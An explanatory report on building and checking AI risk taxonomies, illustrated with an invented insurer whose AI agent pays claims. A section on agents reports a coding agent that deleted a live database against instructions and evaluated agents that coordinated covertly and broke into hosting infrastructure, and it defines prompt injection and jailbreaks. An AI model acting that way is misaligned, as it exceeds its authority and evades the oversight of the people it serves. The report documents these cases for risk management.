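# Risk taxonomies for deployed AI and how well they cover rare, systemic failures

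## What a risk taxonomy does, and what counts as a rare or systemic failure

A risk taxonomy is a set of categories into which an organisation sorts what can go wrong. Banks have kept such lists for more than twenty years, and organisations that use AI in their work now either extend their existing list or write a new one. Staff use the categories to decide which failures to test for, monitor and request money to prevent, so often nobody is responsible for a failure that has no category. The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors agree international standards, warns in its guidelines chapter *Operational risk* (2026) that an inconsistent taxonomy makes a bank more likely to miss a risk or give nobody the job of controlling it.

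Such lists work well for frequent faults in a single system, like a misread form, but less well for failures that happen once in decades or spread from one system through a whole firm or industry.

The insurer in this example, its figures and its mishaps are all invented. It receives one million claims a year, or about 4,000 per working day. An AI agent (software that acts on its own decisions, here by sending money) reads each claim, decides whether to approve it and pays the approved ones. The agent runs on one external model, rented from the company that built it. A second model from the same provider checks the payments.

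The insurer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, whether or not it built the system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, also distinguishes the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, from the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

### From a category to a control

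A taxonomy lists kinds of failure, while a risk register lists an organisation's own risks, one per row, each with an owner, a rating and its controls. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) give a template for a register in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The template's columns include a description, a category, a likelihood, an impact, a rating that combines those two, a response with its cost, an owner and a status. They wrote it for cybersecurity, but little in it is specific to that field. They want each description to be a short scenario. In one of their examples, construction work severs an unprotected fibre-optic cable, which cuts off a data centre and makes the firm's financial systems unavailable.

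At the insurer, for example, a customer might send the same repair invoice through the app and by email, and the agent might open two claims and pay both. The risk manager files this under processing errors. The likelihood is high because some duplicates are almost certain among 4,000 claims a day, and the impact is low because each one costs the price of a repair. Together, these give a medium rating for inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. The head of claims becomes the risk's owner. The control is the second model, which compares each payment with earlier ones on the same policy and holds any match for a clerk. With this control in place, the manager gives a low rating for residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. The owner can check whether the control still works by counting the duplicates that get through each month.

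The method works for a risk like this, but the "low" at the end depends on the checker catching what the agent misses. The Basel guidelines describe dual controls as two or more separate entities, usually people, that act together to protect a sensitive function. Two models from one provider may not be separate enough to fail independently. If the provider ships an update that makes both misread invoice dates, the agent pays the duplicates and the checker passes them. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a cause. It would undo the control on this row and on every other row that relies on the checker, and a manager who read the rows one at a time would not see it.

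Categories have a second use further up the organisation. Quinn and colleagues describe how enterprises combine the registers of their parts into a risk profile, a ranked list of the most significant risks only, from which senior managers decide where to spend. Consistent categories let someone add up related entries. If the claims, IT and purchasing departments each file trouble with the same model under a different heading, senior managers may see three modest risks, or none, and never the large one behind them. (Ratings add a problem of their own, since multiplying likelihood by impact can put a weekly nuisance level with a rare disaster.)

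The insurer also has to decide whose losses count. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast two standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including welcome effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. If the agent refuses valid claims, it helps the insurer meet a profit target, at least until someone sues. Under the safety definition, every claimant who goes without a payment may count as harmed. A risk register based only on the first definition could omit this risk, and refining the ratings later would not add it. Ziosi and colleagues place such choices in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies, analyses, evaluates or mitigates risks.

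### Operational risk and the seven Basel event types

Few firms build a taxonomy from scratch, and many take theirs from banking. Bank regulators class most failures of the kind described so far as operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition covers losses from legal risk, such as a fine or settlement over wrongly refused claims, but not losses from strategic or reputational risk, such as the business that the insurer loses after newspapers report the refusals. The 2026 guidelines soften that exclusion with a request that banks consider both risks where appropriate.

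The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, which sets how much capital a bank must hold against operational losses, sorts those losses into seven event types.

| Event type | Where the losses come from | A case at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Deliberate fraud, theft or rule-breaking that involves an insider | A clerk gets the agent to pay a relative's false claim |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft or hacking by outsiders | A claimant sends fabricated photographs of damage |
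| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law; discrimination | A former claims handler wins a case over dismissal |
| Clients, products and business practices | Failure to meet a professional duty to clients; flaws in a product | A court awards damages for valid claims that the agent refused |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism | A flood wrecks the head office |
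| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdown of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | The external model goes offline for an afternoon |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions; trouble with vendors and trading partners | The agent pays one invoice twice |

The list has been in use for two decades. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) already had the same format, and EU banking law later included the event types in an annex headed *Loss event type classification* (2011). The Basel rules are for banks, but an established, ready-made list is an obvious one to borrow, and the invented insurer has done so. Check kiting, a fraud that exploits the days a cheque takes to clear, appears twice among the list's examples, but none of them mentions AI by name.

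AI faults still fit on the list, often in several places. Suppose the provider updates its model and the agent starts to overpay. One analyst files the loss under "Model / system misoperation", part of execution, delivery and process management. Another files it under "Software", part of business disruption. The purchasing department chooses "Outsourcing", and a lawyer chooses "Model errors", part of clients, products and business practices. Each choice is defensible. The seven types group losses by what happened, but losses from AI faults are related by their cause.

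The Basel Committee met this difficulty with climate change. A storm that damages a branch belongs under physical assets, a lawsuit over misleading green claims under clients and products, and a power cut under business disruption. The Committee kept its seven event types and suggested that banks could make such losses identifiable in their databases, for example with a flag. The 2026 guidelines similarly allow a taxonomy to distinguish causes as well as event types, and to flag risks from models or information technology. A flag for AI would be easy to add and would keep old records comparable with new ones. But a flag in a loss database marks losses that have already happened, so it would not cover failures the firm has yet to suffer.

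That limit matters because the Basel list supports a calculation based on past losses. For larger banks, unless the national supervisor decides otherwise, the capital requirement depends partly on a loss component equal to 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. A failure with a 2% chance of occurring in any year has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of not appearing in a ten-year record. Small losses can also be left out, because the minimum threshold for a loss event is €20,000. A thousand overpayments of €50 would exceed that threshold if grouped as one event, but somebody would first have to notice that they had the same cause.

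### Rare and systemic are different properties

People who worry about what a taxonomy leaves out often fail to distinguish rare failures from systemic ones. A rare failure happens infrequently but does great harm. It is the source of tail risk, the chance of losses far larger than those of an ordinary year. A systemic failure spreads beyond the component where it began, to a whole organisation or to many at once. A failure can be rare, systemic or both.

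A failure can be rare without being systemic. For example, the owner of a burnt-out factory sends the insurer a claim with expertly forged valuations. The agent accepts them and the checker finds nothing wrong. The insurer loses more on this claim than it loses to errors in a normal year, but every other claim that day is handled correctly.

A failure can also be systemic without being rare. About once a month, the provider's service goes down for half an hour. All claims handling at the insurer stops, and so does work at every other firm that depends on the service. The insurer clears the queue by evening with some overtime.

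Rare and systemic failures need different remedies. Requiring a person to approve any payment above a certain size would give the insurer a second chance to catch the forged valuations. For the outages, the insurer needs a rehearsed way to keep the service running without the AI system. Neither measure would help with the other problem. The insurer also has to look for the two kinds of risk differently. For rare failures, it has to judge likelihood and cost with little or no history, and for systemic ones, it has to trace which parts of the business depend on which others.

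Some failures are both rare and systemic, and these are the hardest to place in any list. If a faulty update leads the agent and the checker to misjudge the same kind of damage, payments still go out on time and nothing triggers an alert. This is silent degradation, in which the system keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse. After one working week the agent has decided 20,000 claims, and other insurers that use the same model may have the same problem without knowing it.

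### Three meanings of "systemic"

"Systemic" causes further confusion because boards, financial supervisors and EU lawyers use it to mean different things. Inside a single firm, a failure is systemic when it reaches the whole organisation. The board would reasonably call the agent's errors systemic if they distorted the insurer's payments, then its reserves for future claims, and then the prices based on those reserves.

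Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term "systemic risk" through the finance literature, where it refers to the breakdown of an entire system rather than its individual parts. In that literature, an effect is idiosyncratic if it stays largely within one institution. By this standard, even the complete collapse of an insurer's claims handling is idiosyncratic if other firms carry on as before. It becomes systemic if losses pass along a chain of institutions, or if many insurers fail together. Hacker and colleagues include such simultaneous failures among the systemic risks of AI, because a single fault in a model that many organisations have adopted can disrupt all of them at once.

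The EU AI Act gives the term a third, legal meaning. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that amendments in July 2026 left the definition unchanged.

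Hacker and colleagues think this definition is too narrow. They argue that many kinds of model can discriminate or give false answers on a large scale, and that a threshold for computing power may miss a small model deep inside critical infrastructure while catching a large one that few institutions rely on. The Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But the definition still ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. A modest claims-reading model that half of a country's insurers use would worry a financial supervisor, yet it might well fall outside the Act's definition.

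The legal duties also fall on a different party, the model's provider, which must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules in August 2026, and on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The invented insurer takes on none of these duties merely by using the model. But its risk manager would be wrong to mark "systemic risk" as covered because the provider complies, since a compliant provider can still ship an update that makes the agent and the checker wrong about the same claims.

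## How to build a risk taxonomy for deployed AI

The invented insurer's seven categories come from banking and separate AI losses that have a common cause. Its risk manager now wants categories that keep such losses together, and can start from many existing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 published documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from them. The lists sometimes use the same word for different things. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

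Auditors, developers and lawmakers wrote these lists for their own purposes, so a deployer that copies one also copies choices made for those purposes. To build or adapt a taxonomy, a deployer sets the scope, picks the unit that each entry describes and decides what separates the categories. It then drafts the categories, tests them on real cases and revises them.

### Scope and unit

The taxonomy's scope determines which systems, harms and evidence count, and the rule on evidence matters most for rare failures. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards institute, covers only risks that already had empirical evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This rule avoids arguments about things nobody has seen, but a firm that applies it to its own list will leave out whatever has not happened yet.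 The insurer could instead include any risk if somebody can write down, step by step, how it would happen.

Some lists don't apply to the insurer at all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, covers models, not the systems that deployers run on them. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Those providers must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An insurer that copied this list would have no entry for paying a claim twice.

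A firm should also write down what it has chosen to exclude. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) present the list that their audit firm, Eticas, uses. They state that copyright and patent questions lie outside what an audit of a system can measure, and they advise users to look elsewhere for those. Stretching a nearby category to include these questions would have led users to believe that the list dealt with them.

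The unit is what each entry describes. NIST distinguishes between risks at the level of a model or system, an application, and an ecosystem beyond any single organisation, and notes that the remedies may differ. A deployer can organise its list by model, system, service or organisation. A list organised by model lets the insurer reuse the provider's test results, but the insurer cannot repair a rented model, and its agent and checker would get separate entries that each look sound. Organising by system suits testing, because engineers can run the agent and checker together and one person can be responsible for the result. A list organised by service starts from what customers notice, such as correct and prompt payment, so it covers the clerks and the bank transfer as well as the software. At the level of the whole organisation, an entry such as "reserves set too low" matters a great deal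 to the board but doesn't give anyone a specific task.

For the insurer, the service is probably the best unit, provided that each entry also names the models and suppliers behind it. Filtering the list by supplier then shows how much depends on one company. NIST's example of an ecosystem risk is the "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same model and so tend to fail together. A supplier column in one firm's list can record only that firm's part in a monoculture.

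### What divides the categories

A mishap has a cause, an event and a consequence. For example, a provider changes its model, an insurer's AI agent then overpays, and the insurer loses money. A taxonomy can define its categories by any of the three.

Classifying failures by cause helps identify how to prevent them and who can do so. It also groups failures that are likely to happen together. But nobody may know the cause for weeks, and departments that might be blamed will dispute it. Events are the easiest to record, because staff can see on the day that the agent paid an invoice twice. The Basel list classifies losses by event. Boards budget for consequences and courts rule on them, but an engineer who learns only that the firm lost money won't know what to repair.

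Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 AI risk frameworks and found that they were organized in four ways. Lists by domain of risk, such as privacy or fairness, suit auditors, who plan a separate test for each kind of harm. Lists by stage of the lifecycle suit developers. Lists of ethical principles, such as the OECD's, help governments to agree. One Chinese framework sorts risks by their source. The researchers conclude that no single taxonomy serves every use. This seems right, and it gives deployers a reason to be wary of lists presented as universal.

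IBM's list, *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), suits developers. It groups risks by whether they originate in the input, in inference (the model's processing of that input), in the output, or outside the technology. These groups contain smaller ones, such as fairness and robustness. The entry on hallucination describes the risk, explains why it is a concern, gives a public example and names related entries in other lists. Companies considering AI go through the entries, plan a response to each one that applies, and can document those that do not.

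The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats by what an attacker wants. It lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 more detailed subtechniques, alongside 25 categories of harmful content. A security team can plan its defences around these, but it can't use an attacker's objective to classify an accident, such as the insurer paying an invoice twice.

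NIST classifies its twelve risks by a mix of outcome, object under threat and source. "Confabulation" (confident but false output) is an outcome, "data privacy" is an object under threat, and "value chain and component integration" is a source, covering trouble from third-party parts. The other nine are weapons information, dangerous or hateful content, environmental impacts, harmful bias or homogenisation, human-AI configuration (which includes excessive trust in a machine), information integrity, information security, intellectual property, and obscene or abusive content. If an unannounced change by the provider makes the agent invent a repair cost, and a clerk lets it through because the agent is usually right, the mishap belongs under value chain, confabulation and human-AI configuration.

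Such mixtures are common. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that catalogues list discriminatory outcomes, which are a harm, alongside dataset bias, a mechanism that produces it, and a lack of diversity in the development team, a root cause. A flat list is little help to testers because they treat each differently, measuring the harm, probing the mechanism and recommending changes to the cause. The Eticas taxonomy uses harms as its categories and lists the mechanisms for each in a separate field. The category for unequal outcomes for protected groups, for example, has four mechanisms, including worse service for some groups and design that excludes people with disabilities.

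The EU code similarly separates types of risk from their nature and sources. Providers start from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then consider each risk's nature and its sources, such as the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can reach, and write scenarios for the risks they identify. When considering a risk's nature, they look at whether harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, whether it could set off other failures, and whether anyone could reverse it. These questions would be useful to a deployer too. The insurer could add a column for each to its register with almost no effort, and its rare and systemic risks would stand out more than with likelihood and impact alone.

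### Six risks, sorted twice

The table sorts six risks at the invented insurer first by cause and then by consequence, to make it easier to choose between the two.

| Risk | By cause | By consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one repair invoice twice | The insurer's own process | Money wrongly paid |
| A claimant gets a false claim paid with fabricated photographs | Outsiders | Money wrongly paid |
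| A clerk gets the agent to pay a relative's false claim | Staff | Money wrongly paid |
| The provider's service goes down for half an hour | The provider | Claims paid late |
| A provider's update makes the agent and the checker misjudge the same kind of damage | The provider | Split between money wrongly paid and valid claims refused |
| The agent refuses valid claims from people writing in a second language | Split between the provider and the insurer's own process | Valid claims refused |

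A taxonomy that sorts risks by cause misses the refusals because it divides them between two parties. The model may handle such letters badly, which is the provider's responsibility. The insurer may also have instructed the agent to reject unclear descriptions, which is the claims department's responsibility. Each party rates its own part as minor, and neither has an entry for customers who go unpaid.

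Sorting risks by consequence hides the faulty update. Its overpayments go under "money wrongly paid" with the duplicates and forgeries, where they look like a temporary rise in fraud, and its refusals go under another heading. Neither heading shows that the overpayments and refusals share a cause, although the update may well be the most dangerous of the six risks.

One cause can have several consequences, and one consequence can have several causes, so a firm that sorts risks by only one of these will separate some risks that share the other. The firm can avoid this by recording both the cause and the consequence of each risk.

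Slattery and colleagues also needed two taxonomies to combine the risk lists they had collected, because some lists explained how risks arise, others described harms, and neither kind could cover the contents of the other. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains grouped into seven areas of harm: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

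The causal taxonomy is too coarse for the insurer to use unchanged, because a deployer needs categories of cause that show whom to contact. It would classify a careless update by the provider and a careless instruction by the insurer the same way, as human, unintentional and after deployment. The insurer would need to raise the first with its supplier, but could fix the second by editing a text file.

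*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) directly links technical threats to business losses. It is meant to help engineers who talk about adversarial perturbations communicate with boards that ask about liability. The taxonomy has nine domains: misuse, poisoning (corrupted training data or models), privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (worsening accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Each domain maps to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal, and reputation. For example, a privacy failure leads mainly to a loss of confidentiality and to legal costs such as fines.

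Huwyler derived the domains from 47 sources, then linked them to losses, aligned them with standards and law, and checked them against incidents. The domains contain 53 sub-threats, each of which had to manifest in a distinct way and be supported by documented evidence. The mapping to losses would let the insurer price a risk that an engineer warns about. The insurer would first have to widen the supply-chain domain, because Huwyler defines it by attacks, which excludes a provider's honest mistakes.

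### Overlaps and gaps

A risk manager wants categories that don't overlap, so that each loss is counted once, and that cover every risk, so that each has an owner. It is hard to achieve both, because narrow definitions leave gaps between categories, and definitions broad enough to close those gaps overlap. Slattery and colleagues found that many taxonomies prioritize completeness and let risks span several categories, while others are compact but omit some risks.

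Their own two taxonomies handle the problem differently. In the causal taxonomy, every question has "other" among its answers, so each risk has exactly one place and none is left out. But "other" becomes a large category. It holds about a fifth of the risks on the question of who or what causes the risk, including those that arise between people and AI systems. The domain taxonomy permits overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, is relevant to both misinformation and malicious use, and the coders picked the most relevant domain so that they could count it once.

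The categories in official lists can also overlap. The EU code describes its five types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". NIST suggests that organisations could regroup its twelve risks under technical failures, human misuse and ecosystem risks, and its own rough grouping puts data privacy under all three.

For rare and systemic failures, a gap in the taxonomy does more damage than an overlap. If two managers both prepare for a faulty update, the insurer wastes some of their time. If each assumes the other is handling it, or if neither has a category for it, nobody prepares. So it makes sense to let category descriptions overlap, but to give each risk one primary category for adding up losses. The "other" category also needs an owner, because if it keeps growing, it usually contains risks that should have their own category.

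The number of categories matters too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a category if it would need two different test methods, and merge two categories if auditors would always test them together. This has given them 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, few enough for an audit team to keep in mind. The rule favours failures that somebody already knows how to test, which is a drawback for covering rare ones. Eticas partly makes up for this by keeping untested mechanisms on the list as visibly empty entries.

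### Three sources of categories

Most firms will draw their risk categories at least partly from existing sources, such as other people's frameworks, laws and company policies, or records of past failures.

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that starts from existing categories and changes them only where they fail. They copied the risks from the 74 documents into a database, keeping the original wording. For the causal taxonomy, they began with a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy, which classifies dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether the cause lay inside or outside the system. They sorted a sample of the risks, looked for themes among those that did not fit, rewrote the categories and sorted a further sample. After three rounds, the categories had stabilised.

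The domain taxonomy began with six areas of risk from language models that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. The risks that most often did not fit these areas concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The final version adds a seventh domain for system failures and new subdomains in other domains.

This is quicker than sorting the risks from scratch, and the insurer could do a small version with its own risks and IBM's list. But the starting scheme influences how people see the risks, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, and a list compiled from other lists will miss risks that all of those lists miss. One person coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has formally tested whether others would code it the same way. The material also keeps growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports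 about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks in the first version, released in August 2024, and more than 1,700 categories in the December 2025 version.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) was an early attempt to build a taxonomy from existing rules. Researchers from Virtue AI, Stanford and other institutions collected eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies that develop large general-purpose models. They read every line by hand because a language model might have invented risks. Then they matched passages that described similar risks in different words. For example, OpenAI forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified reviewer, while Google forbade the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers recorded the shared risks once and listed accounting and government services,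 which only Google mentioned, separately. This produced 314 detailed risks, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then 4: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

Every entry in such a list can be traced to a rule, which helps when a regulator asks why it is there. But the list covers only what governments and companies had decided to restrict by 2024. Of 13 sets of company policies, more than ten covered each of the main categories of system security, but only six explicitly discussed unsafe autonomous operation. The list also does not draw on companies' plans for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because those plans do not prohibit any use. And the rules change quickly. OpenAI's 2024 policy was already less detailed on operational risks than its 2023 policy.

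Incidents give a more realistic picture of what goes wrong. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. It describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities in seven domains, although its group counts add up to only 624. Toxic or misleading output is the largest group, with 66 incidents, followed by discriminatory outcomes with 57. Drift after deployment has 13.

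Those counts depend on what outsiders can see. An offensive chatbot reply reaches the newspapers, but an insurer that overpays for hail damage may not notice the error or disclose it. Huwyler suspects that biases and drift seldom appear in incident records because companies do not disclose internal failures. The scoring makes this problem worse, because Muhammad and colleagues base a group's likelihood on how often its incidents appear in the database. Rarely reported groups therefore start with the lowest scores, whether their failures are rare or hidden.

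The insurer can reasonably use all three sources by basing the first draft on an existing framework, checking the law for duties it must not miss, and comparing the draft with real incidents.

| Taxonomy | Built from | Top-level division |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Published frameworks | Who or what causes the risk, intent, timing |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Published frameworks | 7 areas of harm |
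| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | 24 government and company policies | 4 broad kinds of risk |
| Bagehorn and colleagues (IBM) | Research, real examples, experts | 4 places where risks originate |
| NIST | Existing evidence, consultation | 12 risks, by outcome, object or source |
| European Commission (code of practice) | AI Act, expert drafting in several rounds | 5 types of risk, with separate lists of sources and characteristics |
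| Huwyler | Literature, standards | 9 threat domains, mapped to 5 kinds of loss |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | Threat research, gaps in earlier frameworks | 19 attacker objectives, plus harmful content |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues (Eticas) | Audit experience | 10 categories of harm |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Reported incidents | 7 technical domains |

### Trying the draft on real cases

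The cheapest trial is to have two people sort the same past mishaps separately. If they disagree, a definition is unclear or two categories overlap. If neither can place a case, there is a gap. The insurer should include near misses and a few cases from other firms, since its own history consists mostly of small errors. (Huwyler's check, against 133 public incidents, was of this general kind.)

A stricter test of a category is whether it leads to a measurement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues followed one risk, the leak of personal data, from its entry in the taxonomy to a grade. To assess disclosure, in which a model reveals personal data that someone had entered into its context, they used published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed none of the email addresses in the test when given no example of a leak, 51% when given one example, and 84% when given three.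 These results scored 1, 4 and 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. The worst score sets the grade for the category, which was E, the lowest. An average would have hidden the most useful finding, that slight effort was enough to make the model's protection fail.

The same rate can also mean different things for different mechanisms. For disclosure, the highest severity begins at a rate of 60%. For personal data that a model has memorised in training, it begins at 30%, because nobody using the model put the data there or has any reason to expect it. (The auditors also marked the result "SYSTEMIC", by which they mean only that more than one check went badly, a fourth sense to add to the three already in use.)

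The insurer can ask the same question about its own draft. The entry "AI goes wrong" fails because it is too vague to measure. "Faulty update affects both models" passes if someone can say what to measure, such as how often the agent and the checker make the same error on old claims with known answers.

### Revising for agents

Revising a taxonomy can involve merging categories, as Cisco's list shows. Nine months after the first version, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a second. One of the two main changes was to combine the separate objectives for prompt injection, in which smuggled instructions redirect a model, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers could not agree on how to classify difficult attacks, and software that had to tell the two apart became less reliable. The new version keeps the useful distinctions, such as where the malicious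 input came from, at a lower level.

The other change was a new objective, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that go wrong without any identifiable outside instruction. It covers agents that exceed their authority, drift from their goal, or game the measure of their success. Cisco gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, during a change freeze and after repeated instructions not to change anything. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cisco classifies this case as both excessive agency and reward hacking.

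The addition fits the original design awkwardly, because an objective used to be an attacker's goal and this one has no attacker. The top level now mixes attackers' goals with malfunctions, which is a sensible compromise for covering failures that deployers of agents face. To keep the boundaries clear, Cisco wrote a detailed specification for each category, with examples of what belongs in it and what doesn't. If the insurer's agent stops asking for photographs of damage, the right category depends on whether it followed an instruction in a claimant's document or dropped the step by itself. The insurer would defend against the first by screening documents and against the second by limiting what the agent can skip.

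Revisions can also make old records hard to interpret. When Eticas broadened its category for leaks of personal data to include confidential business data, it renamed the category but kept the old identifier linked to the new entry. Each audit also records which version of the taxonomy it used. The insurer needs a similar arrangement before its first revision, or it will not be able to tell a real rise in losses from a change of definition.

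### One register or two

The insurer can add the AI risks to its existing operational risk register or keep a separate register for them.

The main argument for a single register is that the existing one already has authority. The board reads it, budgets depend on it, and the head of claims is responsible for duplicate payments whether a clerk or an agent makes them. A second register could give the same risk two owners and two ratings, and senior managers who add up related entries across departments would have to remember to check both. Slattery and colleagues recommend integrating the taxonomies into existing risk management, and Huwyler designed a workflow for this.

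Those who favour keeping AI risks separate doubt that the existing framework can handle them. Chang and colleagues argue that AI brings challenges that traditional security and risk frameworks do not fully capture, and NIST notes that AI risks can differ from those of ordinary software or intensify them. Specialists also need far more detail than a board does, and a register with a row for each of 112 attack subtechniques would be useless to everyone else. AI risk lists also change faster. Cisco revised its list after nine months, while a bank that changed its event types that often would ruin its loss records. In a shared register, a few AI rows could also be overlooked among hundreds about floods and payroll.

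Bagehorn and colleagues offer a compromise between the two. They recognise that many organisations have already classified their systems under existing definitions and do not want to start again, so IBM's open-source tools store links between the entries of different taxonomies. A firm can keep its old categories and look up the corresponding AI ones. The linked entries seldom match perfectly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label each of their links as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. Their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten links to eight frameworks, and none is exact.

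All of this advice comes from people who build taxonomies, and none of them compared firms that keep one register with firms that keep two, so the choice rests on argument. The stronger arguments for separation, about detail and pace, support a separate taxonomy, which a firm can have without a separate register. A company with hundreds of AI systems may still need a working list for its specialists. Someone then has to copy every serious entry into the main register, and a rare failure that has caused no losses is the easiest to omit.

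The hypothetical insurer runs one agent and one checker, so it keeps a single register. It keeps the Basel event type in each row and adds columns for cause, consequence and supplier. By filtering by supplier, the risk manager can see together for the first time the half-hour outages, the faulty update and the duplicate payments, whose only control is the provider's second model.

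## How to check what a taxonomy leaves out

The insurer's register now shows which of its risks share a supplier, but it cannot show which risks are missing. To find those, the risk manager does a coverage check, which compares the register with a list someone else compiled. Coverage is the share of risks or incidents in a reference set that fit a category in the taxonomy.

### Running a coverage check

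The manager chooses a reference set, checks whether the insurer's own list has a category for each item, and counts the items that have none.

Suppose the reference set is the 24 subdomains that Slattery and colleagues drew up for the MIT AI Risk Repository. The manager compares them with the six risks that the insurer has already sorted by cause and consequence. Duplicate payments, outages and the faulty update all match "lack of capability or robustness". The fabricated photographs and the clerk's false claim match "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The refusals of claims written in a second language match "unequal performance across groups". The six risks match 3 of the 24 subdomains, so coverage is 12.5%.

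Many of the 21 empty cells don't matter to an insurer, which doesn't need entries for AI weapons or the welfare of AI systems. The manager writes down a reason for each exclusion. Other empty cells are gaps. Claims contain medical details, so the register needs a row for privacy. A claimant could hide instructions to the agent in a document, which is a security risk. Clerks may stop reading what the agent sends them, and nobody may be able to explain to a customer why the agent refused a claim. The cell for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, is also empty, although the agent and the checker interact on every payment.

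A filled cell can also leave out risks. The faulty update shares its cell with duplicate payments, so an insurer that listed only the duplicates would have scored the same 12.5%. None of the 24 subdomains specifically covers organisations that fail together because they rent the same model. The description of multi-agent risks comes closest, since it mentions cascading failures. The insurer could therefore fill every cell and still have no entry for provider concentration, the dependence of many firms on a few suppliers.

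The reference set should therefore come from sources that were not used to build the taxonomy. A firm that builds its list from the MIT repository and then checks it against the repository will get a high score that means little. The repository also concentrates on model developers and often overlooks what smaller deployers need, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Mishaps at other insurers make a useful second reference set.

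Counting cells also treats every gap as equally serious. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks in their repository are, or how they interact. Expert ratings can help a firm decide which gaps to look at first. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey that asked participants to judge 24 categories of AI risk over the next five years, including how likely each was.

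### What published frameworks and laws leave out

Slattery and colleagues ran this kind of check on the 74 documents from which they had extracted their 1,725 risks. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, or about a third, and coverage ranged from 1 to 20. (The often-quoted average of 34% comes from the 2024 version of the repository.) A low score is not always a fault, since a list about language models has no reason to cover everything. But a deployer that adopts a single published framework should expect it to omit most of the subdomains.

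The documents cover some risks far more than others. More than 75% discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only two discuss the welfare of AI systems, and only 7%, or about five, include multi-agent risks. That 7% is the study's most important figure for a firm worried about failures that spread. Slattery and colleagues point out that most frameworks focus on language models and cover agents less, and they expect multi-agent risks to need more attention as AI systems interact more.

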